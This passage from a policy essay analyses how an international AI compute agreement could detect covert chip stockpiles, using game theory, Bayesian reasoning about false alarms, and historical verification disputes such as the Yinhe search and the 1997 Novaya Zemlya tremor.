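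Their conclusion is compatible with the more hopeful ones from 2025, because a state could monitor every known chip perfectly and still miss a site of this size. How quickly such a site could break an agreement depends on the compute limit the agreement sets. Running at 40% of peak speed, 10,000 H100s would pass 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling in the draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in about three days. Two of the other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare have a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP, which the same site would need eight years to reach. A site with 100,000 H100s would reach it in under ten months. The institute's draft would cover hidden sites by monitoring any cluster larger than 16 H100s, but satellites can't find clusters anywhere near that small, so the draft depends almost entirely on the original count of chips.

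### How much Plan A expects a covert project to have

Plan A accepts that some chips will go untracked but argues that they will be too few to matter. Astral Codex Ten reports an estimate that the US and Chinese governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. Kokotajlo's team also modelled what would happen if China began setting chips aside a year before the deal. If both governments did their jobs well, the team puts an 80% probability on China being able to hold between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute when the deal began without the United States getting unambiguous evidence. The United States might still have weaker evidence, and an agreement has to specify what that would justify.

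These percentages cannot be compared directly with Greenblatt's 5%, because they are shares of the world's compute and his figure is an error in one country's total. If China had a fifth of the world's compute, 1.4% of the world total would be 7% of its own stock. The top of the range is less than a third of the 5% or so that Koopmanschap and Barten expect public tracing to leave unaccounted for. Plan A therefore assumes that governments with inspectors and spies can do several times better than researchers working from public sources, which is plausible but untried.

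One part of the scenario follows a covert Chinese project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25% of the roughly 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029. This is towards the lower end of the team's range. When a reader pointed out that the team's median estimate for a secret project was 1.5 million, they were told that this figure did not yet allow for the chance of detection. The scenario is therefore not a worst case, but 500,000 is still five times the 100,000 that Koopmanschap and Barten give as the largest single site nobody could rule out.

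### Whether so small a project would be slow

Kokotajlo's team expects a covert project to be slow because AI research needs compute for experiments as well as for final training runs. In a comment in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a team member estimates that the project would have about a thirtieth of the compute each leading developer had before the deal. It would also struggle to use the best legal AI systems for its research, because monitors would be watching how people used them. In the team's model, the project has about a 10% chance of building AI that matches top human experts across the board before 2040 without being detected. The team puts the chance that the deal will have collapsed or seriously weakened by then at around 50%.

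If reaching that level were the decisive prize in the earlier calculation, a 10% chance of success would be low enough to deter cheating for a prize worth 100, just low enough for one worth 200, and too high for one worth 1,000.

One reader questioned why the covert project would take so long. In Plan A's scenario, an unrestrained race would reach superintelligence about a year after the pause begins in 2030, yet the covert project seems to need until about 2044. To see what this timeline assumes, suppose research speed is proportional to compute raised to a power a. A project with a thirtieth of a leading developer's compute would then need 30^a years to match one year of that developer's progress. If half of the necessary advances leak from legal research, the project has to make only the other half itself.

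| Dependence on compute (a) | Years needed with no leaks | Years needed if half leaks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 15 |
| 0.75 | 13 | 6.4 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 2.7 |
| 0.25 | 2.3 | 1.2 |

This calculation is far cruder than the team's model, and it ignores the extra chips developers would have added during a race. But it shows how strongly the finish date depends on a. For the project to finish in 2044, a must be just under 0.8 and nothing can leak. If a were 0.5, the project would finish in 2035, or before the end of 2032 if half of the advances leaked.

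Nobody knows the right value for research that AI systems mostly do themselves. Greenblatt's median guess is that progress would become about 20 times faster once a company had automated its research. But he gives a one-in-four chance that it would be barely faster than before, mainly because the automated researchers would all be waiting for the same chips. A covert project would be slow if chips are that much of a bottleneck, but could be fast otherwise.

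Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the fast case would make the present situation even more dangerous than the deal. If a hidden project could reach superintelligence in two years on so few chips, he argued, the main developers could do it in a few months with all of theirs. This is a good argument for preferring a deal to a race, but a weaker one for thinking the deal would be safe, because the agreement would hold back only the main developers. Safety would then depend on somebody finding the covert project before it finishes.

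Leaks are a particular problem for Plan A because it requires developers to publish their research. Kokotajlo's team tries to limit the damage by getting most permitted progress from additional chips, since a covert project can't copy a data centre the way it can copy an algorithm. Some advances are also hard to copy, such as large collections of training exercises or methods that work only at great scale. Another reader asked what would stop the project from rediscovering the algorithms that everyone else had agreed to leave alone, and the plan offers no firm barrier to that. The team responds to a related worry, about a sudden leap to brain-like AI, by arguing that people have long looked for one without success and that leaps which work on little compute have been rare.

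Keeping discoveries secret would not necessarily be safer than sharing them. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a reader who wanted legal limits on sharing discoveries suggested allowing only vetted scientists to do advanced research and placing American and Chinese officials in each other's laboratories. Someone replied that both governments would then learn of any extremely efficient algorithm, and either could run it on hidden chips without the other knowing. Those two governments are also the best able to build a covert project.

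The same number of hidden chips is more dangerous under a halt than under Plan A. One of Kokotajlo's team observed that 100,000 hidden chips would give a state little advantage while legal AI kept improving, but might give it a large one if everybody else had stopped. The team worries much more about covert projects if the deal begins when AI systems are already doing most AI research, because a cheater would then have less left to do. Governments that waited until then would also be trying to make their first count of chips when hiding them was most worthwhile.

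## Setting the evidence needed to raise an alarm

Suppose inspectors cannot account for 300,000 of a rival's chips. The rival could be running a covert project, or the estimate of how many chips it has could be wrong. An agreement has to specify in advance how many chips must be unaccounted for to raise an alarm, and what the other side may do in response.

### Why fewer missed violations mean more false alarms

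Suppose a state has about 10 million chips, and its rival's estimate of the total is within 500,000 of the truth 95% of the time, with errors that follow a bell curve. If the state is honest, the estimate will exceed the declared count by zero on average, and if it hides 500,000 chips, by 500,000 on average. But errors in the estimate can raise an honest state's gap or lower a cheater's, so many gaps could come from either.

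| Gap that counts as an alarm | Chance of an alarm if the state is honest | Chance of an alarm if it hides 500,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 180,000 | 24% | 90% |
| 410,000 | 5% | 64% |
| 580,000 | 1% | 37% |
| 770,000 | 0.1% | 14% |

Lowering the threshold raises both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. To catch 90% of such projects with a false-alarm rate of 5%, the rival would need an estimate that is usually within about 340,000 chips instead of 500,000. Smaller projects are harder to detect. At the same false-alarm rate, the original estimate would reveal a project with 100,000 chips only 11% of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden compute to be the first part of enforcement to fail as dangerous training requires fewer chips.

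In *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, O'Neill (1991) plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold and calls the result an identification curve. The curve runs from 0% on both rates, where inspectors never accuse anyone, to 100% on both, where they always do. The government chooses a point on the curve by setting the threshold, but the curve itself depends on the quality of the evidence.

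A detection rate is meaningless without the false-alarm rate, because an agency could detect 100% of violations by reporting one every time. O'Neill recalls that in 1979 American intelligence agencies rated their ability to verify arms limits by the chance of detection alone, and counted 90% or more as "high confidence".

### How likely a violation is after an alarm

Even a good test can produce mostly false alarms if violations are rare. Let p be the chance of a covert project before the test (the prior), q the chance that the test detects a real one, and f the false-alarm rate. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that a project exists after an alarm:

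pq / (pq + (1 − p)f)

Suppose p is 5%, q is 90% and f is 5%. In 1,000 such cases, 50 would involve a real project, and 45 of those would set off an alarm. The other 950 would produce 47.5 false alarms. An alarm therefore means about a 49% chance of a real project. If p is 1% instead, there are 9 true alarms for every 49.5 false ones, and the chance falls to about 15%.

O'Neill points out that two officials can reasonably disagree about what the same alarm shows because they began with different views of the other country. After an alarm from this test, an official who had thought there was a 30% chance of a covert project should be 89% sure of one, while a colleague who started at 1% should still think it unlikely.

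A real inspection system would run many checks. If it runs 20 independent checks, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. The inspectors could reduce this to 5% by setting each check's false-alarm rate at 0.26%. In the chip-counting example, however, that would cut the chance of finding the 500,000 hidden chips from 64% to 21%.

The same arithmetic applies when a verifier concludes that a state is complying. Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks: checking that declared work is what the state claims, that it follows the rules, that known data centres are doing nothing else, and that no other data centres exist. They mention 90% confidence as a level a verifier might accept for each task. If the doubts are independent, a verifier who is 90% sure on each task is only 66% sure that the state is complying.

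Combining evidence works better when one source confirms another. With a 5% prior, a second alarm from an equally good and independent test would raise the chance that a project exists from 49% to 94%. But the two sources must be able to go wrong separately, because two agencies that rely on the same satellite photograph or informant have little more evidence than one.

### How sure a government should be before acting

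The probability that justifies acting depends on what the government would do. Let Cf be the cost of acting against an innocent state and Cm the cost of ignoring a real violation. If the chance of a violation is P, acting has an expected cost of (1 − P)Cf and ignoring the evidence has an expected cost of P × Cm. Acting is better if

P × Cm > (1 − P)Cf

which rearranges to

P > Cf / (Cf + Cm)

Baker and colleagues suggest responding to ambiguous evidence with steps of increasing cost: requesting clarification, conducting a focused investigation, verifying more intrusively, temporarily pausing a computing cluster, and imposing partial penalties. The table assigns invented costs to some of these steps, adds the destruction of data centres, and sets Cm at 50.

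| Response | Cost if the state is innocent | Probability of a violation needed |
|---|---|---|
| Request for clarification | 0.1 | 0.2% |
| Inspection | 1 | 2% |
| Temporary pause of a cluster | 10 | 17% |
| Partial penalties | 50 | 50% |
| Destruction of data centres | 200 | 80% |

An agreement therefore needs several thresholds. The alarm that gave a 49% chance of a project would justify an inspection or a pause, but it would be far too weak to justify destruction. With a 5% prior, an inspection would be worthwhile even before any alarm, which supports routine visits. If the test then found nothing, the probability would fall to about 0.6% and the inspectors could stop there.

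Keeping Cm at 50 throughout is a simplification. Strictly, Cm is how much worse it is to ignore a real violation than to respond to it, so it depends on how much good the response would do. An inspection that finds a covert project has not yet stopped it, and a pause that switches off the wrong cluster achieves nothing even if the accusation is right.

### What false alarms cost over the life of an agreement

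False alarms also make an agreement less valuable to states that keep it. An example is the earlier repeated game with payoffs R = 3 and P = 1, d = 0.9, and the assumption that any alarm starts a permanent race. Without false alarms, cooperating is worth 20 more in total than racing.

Now let f be the chance of a false alarm each year. The gain from cooperating becomes

(R − P) / (1 − d(1 − f))

With a false alarm rate f of 5%, this is 2/0.145, or 13.8. False alarms reduce the gain by 31% even though nobody has cheated. A rate of 1% would reduce it by 8%. If the inspectors ran 20 checks a year, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, and treated any alarm as final, the states would lose 85% of the gain.

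False alarms also make cheating harder to deter, because a state that complies may end up in a race anyway. With T = 5, inspectors need an 11% chance of detecting cheating in each period if there are no false alarms, and a 21% chance if the false-alarm rate is 5%. With these payoffs, each extra percentage point of false alarms requires two more percentage points of detection.

The obvious remedy, forgiving alarms that are probably false, can fail. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) explains why, using a cartel whose members agree to restrict output and keep prices high. Each firm can see the market price but not how much the others are selling, so a low price may mean that a member has cheated or that customers are buying less. The firms therefore start a price war whenever the price falls below a set level.

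If the threat of a price war works, no firm cheats, and every firm knows that weak demand caused any low price. They still have to fight the price war, because if they excused low prices, each firm could cheat and blame the market. Two states that relied on a similar threat would sometimes have to race after an alarm that both believed to be false.

Members of a compute agreement, unlike those of this cartel, can investigate an alarm before they retaliate. If inspections cleared up 80% of false alarms, the effective false-alarm rate would fall from 5% to 1%, and the loss from 31% to 8%.

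The states can also agree to resume cooperation after a limited race, as Green and Porter's firms do after a price war. If the race lasts n years, the gain from cooperating is

G = (R − P) / (1 − d + df(1 − d^n))

and the threat deters cheating if

d(q − f)(1 − d^n)G ≥ T − R

The second condition contains q − f because cheating is deterred only by the extra risk of an alarm it creates. With 90% detection and 5% false alarms, a two-year race is enough and reduces the loss to 8% without any investigation.

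Later work on the cartel model by Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti suggests that an agreement should punish rarely and severely rather than often and lightly. In a 1992 passage reproduced in *green porter model and aps1986* (2010), Pearce explains that punishing over a wider range of outcomes, but less severely, usually wastes more of the gains from cooperation. The wider range includes weak evidence, which does not reliably distinguish cheating from bad luck.

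The effect is large in the chip-counting example. For each alarm threshold, the next table gives the shortest race that would deter a state from hiding 500,000 chips, and the share of the gain from cooperation that false alarms would then destroy.

| Gap that counts as an alarm | Years of racing needed | Share of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|
| 180,000 | 3 | 37% |
| 410,000 | 3 | 11% |
| 580,000 | 4 | 3% |
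| 770,000 | 16 | 0.8% |

Raising the threshold from 180,000 to 580,000 chips removes most of the loss but adds one more year of racing after each alarm. The calculation assumes that errors in the estimate are independent from year to year. This is optimistic, because a mistake about chips sold long ago would recur every year until somebody corrected it.

A possible decisive advantage changes the conclusion. The threshold of 580,000 misses a covert project 63% of the time in any one year, which is tolerable only if a cheater gains a little each year and inspectors get many chances to catch it. With a prize worth 100 and no false alarms, a covert project's chance of success had to stay below 22%. With a 5% false-alarm rate and a permanent race after any alarm, complying is worth less and the limit falls to 15%. With only a three-year race it falls to 6%, since a cheater that fails can soon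 return to the agreement and has lost little.

A designer who fears a decisive breakthrough therefore wants sensitive detection and a severe penalty, which is the most harmful combination if an alarm leads straight to punishment. The designer can avoid this by letting a small gap in the chip count trigger an inspection and reserving the severe penalty for much stronger evidence.

### When the violator knows the threshold

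The calculations so far treat the detection rate as a fixed property of the test. Game theorists who study inspection do not, because a violator can adapt to the test. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) explain in *Inspection games* that an ordinary statistical test becomes a game once the inspected party can manipulate the data to conceal what it is doing. A state that knew that a gap of 410,000 chips would set off an alarm could hide 200,000 chips, or forge records to make its original stock look smaller.

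Detection rates measured on violators who were not trying to hide overstate the chance of catching those who are. O'Neill gives the example of seismologists who test how well they can tell nuclear explosions from earthquakes, using past explosions that nobody tried to conceal. Even that kind of record hardly exists for covert data centres.

A violator can also choose where to cheat. Baker and colleagues argue that a rational one will choose the part of the system least likely to catch it, so the overall chance of detection is roughly that of the weakest part. If inspectors would catch 95% of violations at declared data centres but only 30% at hidden ones, a determined cheater has about a 30% chance of being caught. Raising the detection rate further at declared sites would add false alarms but do little to deter the cheater.

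The prior probability of cheating used in Bayes' rule also depends on the inspections. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) considers an inspector who can choose whether to verify and who sometimes raises false alarms. If the state always complied, verification would produce only false alarms, so the inspector would stop verifying and the state would then start cheating. In the only stable outcome, the inspector sometimes verifies and the state sometimes cheats.

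In that outcome, the chance of a violation is

1 / (1 + (L/e)(q/f))

where L is what the inspector saves by detecting a violation and e is what a false alarm costs it. If L is 50, e is 20, detection is 90% and the false-alarm rate is 5%, the state cheats about 2% of the time. Doubling the false-alarm rate roughly doubles the cheating, because the inspector is less willing to look.

Avenhaus finds that the inspector can do better by committing in advance to always verify, at an announced false-alarm rate high enough that the state would not gain by cheating. The state's best response is then to comply. The commitment has to be believable, because the inspector will be tempted to stop verifying once the state is behaving well. A treaty could help by fixing how often inspections happen and how large a gap triggers one, so that neither government could quietly relax these terms when relations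 improved. Both governments would have to accept some false alarms to deter cheating.

But more frequent checks are not always useful. Avenhaus also describes a system in which a thorough inspection at the end of each year always reveals any violation, with less reliable visits in between. If the penalty is larger than anything the state could gain in a year, it will comply anyway, and the extra visits only add false alarms. For AI, relying on the annual inspection works only if a covert project needs more than a year to succeed. Rothenstein and Zamir, in *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time*, assume that the harm grows steadily until inspectors find the violation. A covert intelligence explosion might do little harm for months and then decide the contest, so the date of the inspection could matter more than the average delay in detection.

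Wittman (1989), in *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection*, shows that when each side takes the other's behaviour into account, a state will use verification technology less often as the technology improves. As a simplified example, suppose that deterring a state from cheating requires a 45% overall chance of catching it. A test that detects half of all violations must then run 90% of the time, while one that detects 90% need run only half the time. A fall in the number of inspections therefore does not always mean that an agreement is weakening.

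In O'Neill's paradox, an alarm from a better test can leave the inspector less sure that a violation has occurred. In his example, the old test raises an alarm for 30% of violators and 20% of innocent states, and the new one for 76% and 10%. The new test deters so well that the chance of cheating falls from 53% to 12%. After an alarm, the chance of a violation is 63% with the old test but only 50% with the new one, because the inspector has good reason to doubt that the other side would cheat.

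He was answering Reagan administration officials who wanted verification to produce as little ambiguous evidence as possible. A government that made the same demand of a compute agreement could reject the system that best deterred cheating.

A better test can even increase cheating slightly. In another of O'Neill's examples, a new test is especially good at avoiding false alarms, so the inspector becomes more cautious about making accusations. The other state anticipates this, and the chance of cheating rises from 12.5% to 14.3%. Both sides still prefer the new test, because the reduction in false accusations matters more to them than the loss of deterrence.

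### Whether anyone can observe progress towards superintelligence

Governments may care more about how close a rival is to superintelligence than about how many chips it has, but that closeness is much harder to observe. Arnold (2025), a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, makes this case in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* against Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the deterrence by sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues propose. He thinks both governments are likely to misjudge when they need to intervene.

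Chips and data centres are poor indicators of progress if better algorithms or more efficient use of data matter as much as computing power. DeepSeek-R1, whose developer used much less computing infrastructure than the leading American companies, surprised senior American policymakers in January 2025. Progress could also be too fast for intelligence agencies to follow, and it could be spread over many laboratories and sites. Spying on a rival could itself cause a crisis, particularly since an agent sent to monitor a project could also steal its secrets.

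Arnold gives an example of each kind of mistake. American analysts could see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud computing service and wrongly conclude that it was racing ahead. Or they could miss a powerful new model design and respond too late. A state that feared missing such a development might attack on weak evidence, and its rival, knowing this, might attack first.

The rule for acting shows why that pressure is so strong. If wrongly destroying a data centre does 200 units of harm and ignoring a real project does 50, a government should be at least 80% sure before it acts. If it thinks a missed project would do 5,000 units of harm, the threshold drops to about 4%. That is below the 5% prior used above, so the government would strike even without an alarm.

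The rule compares striking only with doing nothing, but an agreement can add a third option of inspecting first and striking only if the inspectors confirm the project. After an alarm that gives a 49% chance of a real project, and with the loss from missing one still set at 5,000, inspecting first is better than striking immediately if the project has less than about a 4% chance of finishing during the inspection. A fast and reliable inspection could therefore restrain even a very frightened government, but it would probably come too late if an intelligence explosion took only days.

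Replying to Arnold in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs could lead to mistaken attacks. But they argue that any race for superintelligence carries these dangers, and that their proposal would reduce them through more openness and clearer warnings. They also say that in most projections, fully automated AI research would take months to years to reach superintelligence, which would leave a rival plenty of time to respond.

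Rejecting deterrence would not make a rival's laboratories any easier to see, but that doesn't make the evidence good enough to act on. The time a government has to respond depends on when it notices a rival's project as well as on how long the project takes. If the project takes six months and the government notices it after five, it has one month to investigate, negotiate and decide.

Hendrycks and Khoja also deny that deterrence needs precise limits announced in advance. They point out that the United States has never said exactly how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to bring nuclear retaliation, and that no rival has tried to find out. Leaving the limit vague may work for obviously extreme acts. It suits a chip count less well, because an honest state that wants to avoid trouble needs to know how large a discrepancy will cause it. A published threshold lets a cheater stay just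 below it, but the agreement could reduce that problem by publishing the size of discrepancy that triggers an inspection and keeping secret which sites and records the inspectors will examine.

Arnold wants governments to watch more indicators, including algorithms, talent and energy, and to set clear thresholds for action. More indicators would help governments miss fewer violations, but each would add false alarms unless several had to point to a violation before governments raised an alarm.

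A compute agreement avoids part of Arnold's problem because inspectors can establish that a state has undeclared chips without knowing how capable its AI is. This makes their task easier, since even developers find it difficult to verify many properties of their own models, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*.

They would still have to work out what the chips were for. Suppose that after an alarm there is a 49% chance that a hidden cluster exists, but only one such cluster in five belongs to a secret state project, and the rest belong to companies that smuggled chips for ordinary business. The chance of a state project is then about 10%. Given the costs in the table of responses, that would justify an inspection but not yet a pause.

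## Responding to an alarm that may be false

In January 1961 the American strategist Fred Iklé asked in *Foreign Affairs* what a state should do after it detects a violation of an arms-control agreement. He argued that inspection alone does not deter cheating, because a potential cheater also considers what will happen if it is caught. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) quotes his warning that a violator may expect to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

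Iklé's *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), a RAND study, had already examined the possible reactions to a violation. World opinion may turn against the violator. The injured state may respond politically, rearm to where it would have been without the agreement, or go further and punish the violator. Iklé expected little from world opinion because people forget quickly. He also doubted that rearming would deter much, since a cheater would gain if undetected and be no worse off if caught.

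How well rearming deters cheating depends on how much the cheater values the agreement. In the repeated game described earlier, restraint is worth 3 a year and an open race only 1, so the cheater would lose 2 a year if the race resumed. Rearming deters too little when the cheater thinks it would do almost as well in a race.

Iklé also assumes in his question that the violation is real. After an alarm that leaves a 49% chance of a covert project, a government needs a response that it can reverse if the other state is innocent, but that does not give a guilty state time to finish the project.

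### Six steps from a query to retaliation

A government can respond in six steps: a private query, an exchange of data, a challenge inspection (a visit at short notice to a site the accuser chooses), a partial suspension, a public accusation and retaliation. The table uses the deadlines in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement where the draft sets them.

| Step | Cost if the accused state is innocent | Time it gives a real violator |
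|---|---|---|
| Private query | Officials' time, unless the query leaks | Up to 5 days |
| Data exchange | Some commercial and military information | None extra if it fits within the same 5 days |
| Challenge inspection | The site's layout and purpose | 1 day if the agreement fixes the terms of access, months if the states have to negotiate them |
| Partial suspension | About $170,000 a day in idle chips at a site with 10,000 H100s | None at that site, but work can continue at others |
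| Public accusation | Reputation, and trust in the agreement | Weeks, while the governments argue |
| Retaliation | Anything from lost trade to war | Months or years with sanctions, little with a successful attack |

Querying the accused state privately is easy, but it alerts a violator, who can then start hiding evidence. The state can reply with electricity bills, customs records and lists of equipment. An honest state may hesitate to hand these over, and a violator can use the time before it replies to forge them.

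A partial suspension means switching off the suspected chips until inspectors know what they are for. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025. At that price, 10,000 would cost $313 million, so suspending them would cost about $170,000 a day, assuming they last five years. Lost business could add a lot more. But suspension is the only step before retaliation that stops a violator from computing, so it may be worth requesting before the inspection.

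A public accusation puts pressure on the accused and may win allies' support if they believe it. Roberts writes that many of America's allies came to distrust its evidence after the Reagan administration failed to convince them that Soviet-backed forces were using chemical and biological weapons in Asia. He adds that disputing the evidence is convenient for governments that do not want to help impose penalties.

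Retaliation can begin with sanctions, but the chips a violator already has will keep working. Iklé also expected governments to have trouble keeping sanctions in place when other policies seemed more important. Cyberattacks and, as a last resort, destroying data centres work faster but are much harder to undo.

### The *Yinhe* and the apology that never came

The Chinese cargo ship *Yinhe* sailed for the Persian Gulf in mid-July 1993. American intelligence agencies believed it was carrying thiodiglycol and thionyl chloride, two ingredients of poison gas, to Iran. *Spy vs Spy* (2018), an account of the affair from the diplomatic history association ADST, says that the supposedly "solid gold" intelligence went straight to the president.

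The United States first asked China privately to turn the *Yinhe* around. In early August China made the dispute public and denied the charge. American ships and aircraft followed the ship for weeks, and Saudi officials then led a search of its 600 containers in the port of Dammam. The search found neither chemical, and the suspect container held toys and ballpoint pens.

The Los Angeles Times' *No Chemicals on Chinese Vessel, State Dept. Says* reported that the State Department called the inconvenience "unfortunate" but did not apologise. China demanded a public apology and about $13 million, which the South China Morning Post's *Legal action threat over Yinhe search* breaks down into $2.93 million for the disrupted voyage and $10 million for the shipping line's reputation. The Los Angeles Times' *China Asks U.S. Apology, Damages for Search of Ship* reported that China also used the mistake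 to cast doubt on a separate American charge that it had sold missile parts to Pakistan.

The search did not end the argument about the original intelligence. Some American officials thought the crew had unloaded or dumped the chemicals on the way, which the shipping line called impossible. Hua Di, a former engineer in China's missile programme, told the Stanford University News Service that the chemicals had been on the first loading list but that Chinese customs had stopped them. He blamed the US government for not raising the matter privately before the ship sailed. If he was right, an early query could have settled the matter with little effort.

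A compute agreement could set the wording of an apology and the rules for compensation in advance. If inspectors found nothing, the accuser would issue the agreed statement and pay the direct costs, without having to say its intelligence was foolish. Secrecy is harder to guarantee, because an innocent state that expects the search to clear it may prefer to make the accusation public, as China did.

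A search of a ship like the *Yinhe* can show whether its containers hold a chemical, but a search of a data centre can show only whether it holds chips, not what they were computing last month. However, removing 10,000 chips with their power and cooling equipment would be harder than throwing chemical drums overboard.

### Paying to look inside a tunnel

In 1998 the United States suspected North Korea of building a secret nuclear facility under a mountain at Kumchang-ri. Such a facility would have broken the 1994 Agreed Framework, under which North Korea had frozen its nuclear weapons programme. NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility* describes the evidence: satellite photographs of tunnels and pipelines, enough excavated soil for a reactor hall, and a military construction crew that had also built North Korea's main nuclear complex. North Korean officials said at first that the site was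 for storing food.

Concern in Congress about the site and North Korea's missile programme nearly ended American funding for the fuel oil promised under the 1994 deal. North Korea asked for $300 million to let inspectors in. The United States refused to pay for access, but the two sides reached an agreement on 16 March 1999 that included an American project to improve North Korean potato farming, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., N. Korea Reach Agreement On Suspect Site Inspection*.

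Fourteen Americans entered the site on 20 May and found a large tunnel complex, mostly bare rock, with no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment. On 25 June the State Department concluded that the site did not violate the 1994 agreement, in a statement reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999). A second team found the tunnels unchanged a year later. *Kumchangni*, a summary by the Federation of American Scientists, notes that the site was unsuitable for a reactor but North Korea could have adapted it with substantial changes.

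The United States announced 400,000 tons of food aid to North Korea on 17 May, the day before the team's trip began, which brought the year's total to 600,000 tons, according to the Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 17 May 1999*. NTI values that total at about $300 million, the same as the original demand. The United States insisted that its food aid was purely humanitarian, but whatever its motive, other governments could conclude that a suspicious-looking tunnel can be used to obtain aid.

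Payment for access rewards a state for looking guilty and gives it a reason to delay. A compute agreement can avoid this by making access a duty from the start and tying any benefits to the agreement as a whole. North Korea took 65 days to admit the team after the two sides had agreed on the visit. An unfinished tunnel posed little danger during the delay, but in that time a hidden site with 10,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed could complete 22 training runs of 10^24 FLOP, each at the ceiling in the institute's draft.

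### A tremor near a nuclear test site

On 16 August 1997, seismometers recorded a small tremor near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic islands where Russia has its nuclear test site. Russia had signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty the year before. On 18 August, the CIA warned in a classified alert that Russia had probably tested a weapon. American diplomats protested in Washington and Moscow, and on 27 August the US government said in a statement that the event had "explosive characteristics", as Smith (1997) reported in *U.S. Officials Acted Hastily In Nuclear Test Accusation*.

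The evidence against a test was already available. An international data centre had automatically located the tremor about an hour after it happened. The tremor was under the Kara Sea, where the water is about 400 metres deep, roughly 130 kilometres from the test site. The seismologists Richards and Kim (1997) later compared its waves with those of a past nuclear explosion and found the pattern of an earthquake. There was also a detectable aftershock four hours after the tremor, which a small nuclear test there would not have produced.

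The CIA withdrew the accusation on 4 November, eleven weeks after the tremor, after a panel of four outside experts reviewed the evidence. The panel said the event was almost certainly not nuclear, but would not say whether it was an earthquake or some other explosion. The Arms Control Association's *CIA Says Seismic Event Near Russian Test Site Not a Nuclear Explosion* (1997) reports that many respected seismologists were by then confident it was an earthquake. The panel also thought Russia had been conducting weapons-related experiments at the test site in mid-August, which helps explain why analysts linked the tremor to them.

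The episode did little direct harm, but Russia demanded an apology, according to RFE/RL, and American critics of the treaty used it to argue that nobody could verify compliance. Richards and Kim thought it showed that the instruments could do so, and blamed the way officials had handled the results. An agreement on AI compute therefore needs a technical panel that can publish its findings quickly, before governments commit themselves to an accusation. The panel should also have a narrow question to answer. Russia's accusers needed to know whether the event was nuclear, and inspectors at a data centre may need to know only whether it has broken the agreed limits, without identifying everything it does.

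An alarm about AI would be harder to resolve with technical evidence. Richards and Kim count more than 10,000 seismic stations around the world, so outside scientists could check the American claim with data that neither government controlled. No comparable network records what chips are doing, and the best evidence from a data centre belongs to its operator. The operator may also have a reason to disguise its activity, a problem that does not arise with earthquakes.

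### Going to war on weak evidence

Before the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, the Bush administration cited intelligence that Saddam Hussein had restarted his nuclear programme and possessed chemical and biological weapons. The Wilson Center's *The WMD Commission Report* notes that the failure to find such weapons undercut the main argument for the war. The WMD Commission, which President Bush set up in 2004, found that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgements about Iraq's weapons. The agencies had little good information, made serious errors in analysing it, and did not make clear how much they were assuming.

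*Blood and Treasure*, a study from Brown University's Watson Institute, puts the American budgetary cost of the wars in Iraq and Syria from 2003 to 2023 at $1.79 trillion, or $2.89 trillion including veterans' care to 2050. It estimates that 550,000 to 580,000 people died in the fighting there. These figures include years of war that also had other causes, so they overstate the effect of the intelligence failure alone.

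The mistake was understandable in one respect. Defenders of the agencies pointed to Saddam's past use of such weapons, his deceptions and his obstruction. In terms of Bayes' rule, this record gave analysts a high prior probability, which can hide how weak the new evidence is. For example, a poor test might raise an alarm for 50% of violators and 30% of innocent states. An analyst who already thought a violation 60% likely would move to 71% after an alarm, and may feel confident even though the test has added very little.

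A compute agreement could require inspectors to report how often their evidence would appear if the inspected state were innocent, separately from their view of whether it is guilty. A government could then see how much of its confidence came from the evidence and how much from its opinion of the other side. Attacking would be more dangerous than it was in Iraq, because China and the United States both have nuclear weapons. Waiting may also be more dangerous if a covert AI project could finish within months.

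### Why a thorough inspection can make a state less safe

Inspectors could settle most alarms quickly if they could go anywhere and read everything, but few governments would allow it. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre quote the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that transparency reassures one side that the other is complying but may also reveal the other's weaknesses, which the first could exploit in an arms race or a war. An agreement is possible only if some level of access reassures the inspecting state and is still safe for the inspected one.

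Inspectors at a data centre might learn how the chips connect, where the power enters, which military programmes use the site and how a leading developer organises its research. Some of this is useful for stealing secrets and some for choosing targets. The problem is especially serious between states that might sabotage or destroy each other's data centres if the agreement fails.

The risk of exposing secrets also makes a refusal harder to interpret. Suppose guilty states would refuse an inspection 90% of the time, and innocent states would refuse 30% of the time to protect their secrets. A refusal would then raise the probability of guilt from 49% to 74%. If inspections revealed so little that innocent states refused only 5% of the time, a refusal would raise it to about 95%. Protecting secrets during inspections therefore makes guilty states easier to identify.

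Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative* (War on the Rocks), argues that trying to fix one AI verification problem can worsen another. A state that fears spying restricts what inspectors can see, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. Better analysis does not necessarily help, because software that finds a forbidden training run in a stream of reports can also work out how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computing is. The inspected state also has to worry about what future AI could learn from stored records.

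Daley's historical example is the 1963 negotiation of a nuclear test ban. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Each government based its number on how much doubt and spying it would tolerate, not on seismology. The treaty that followed did not ban underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspections.

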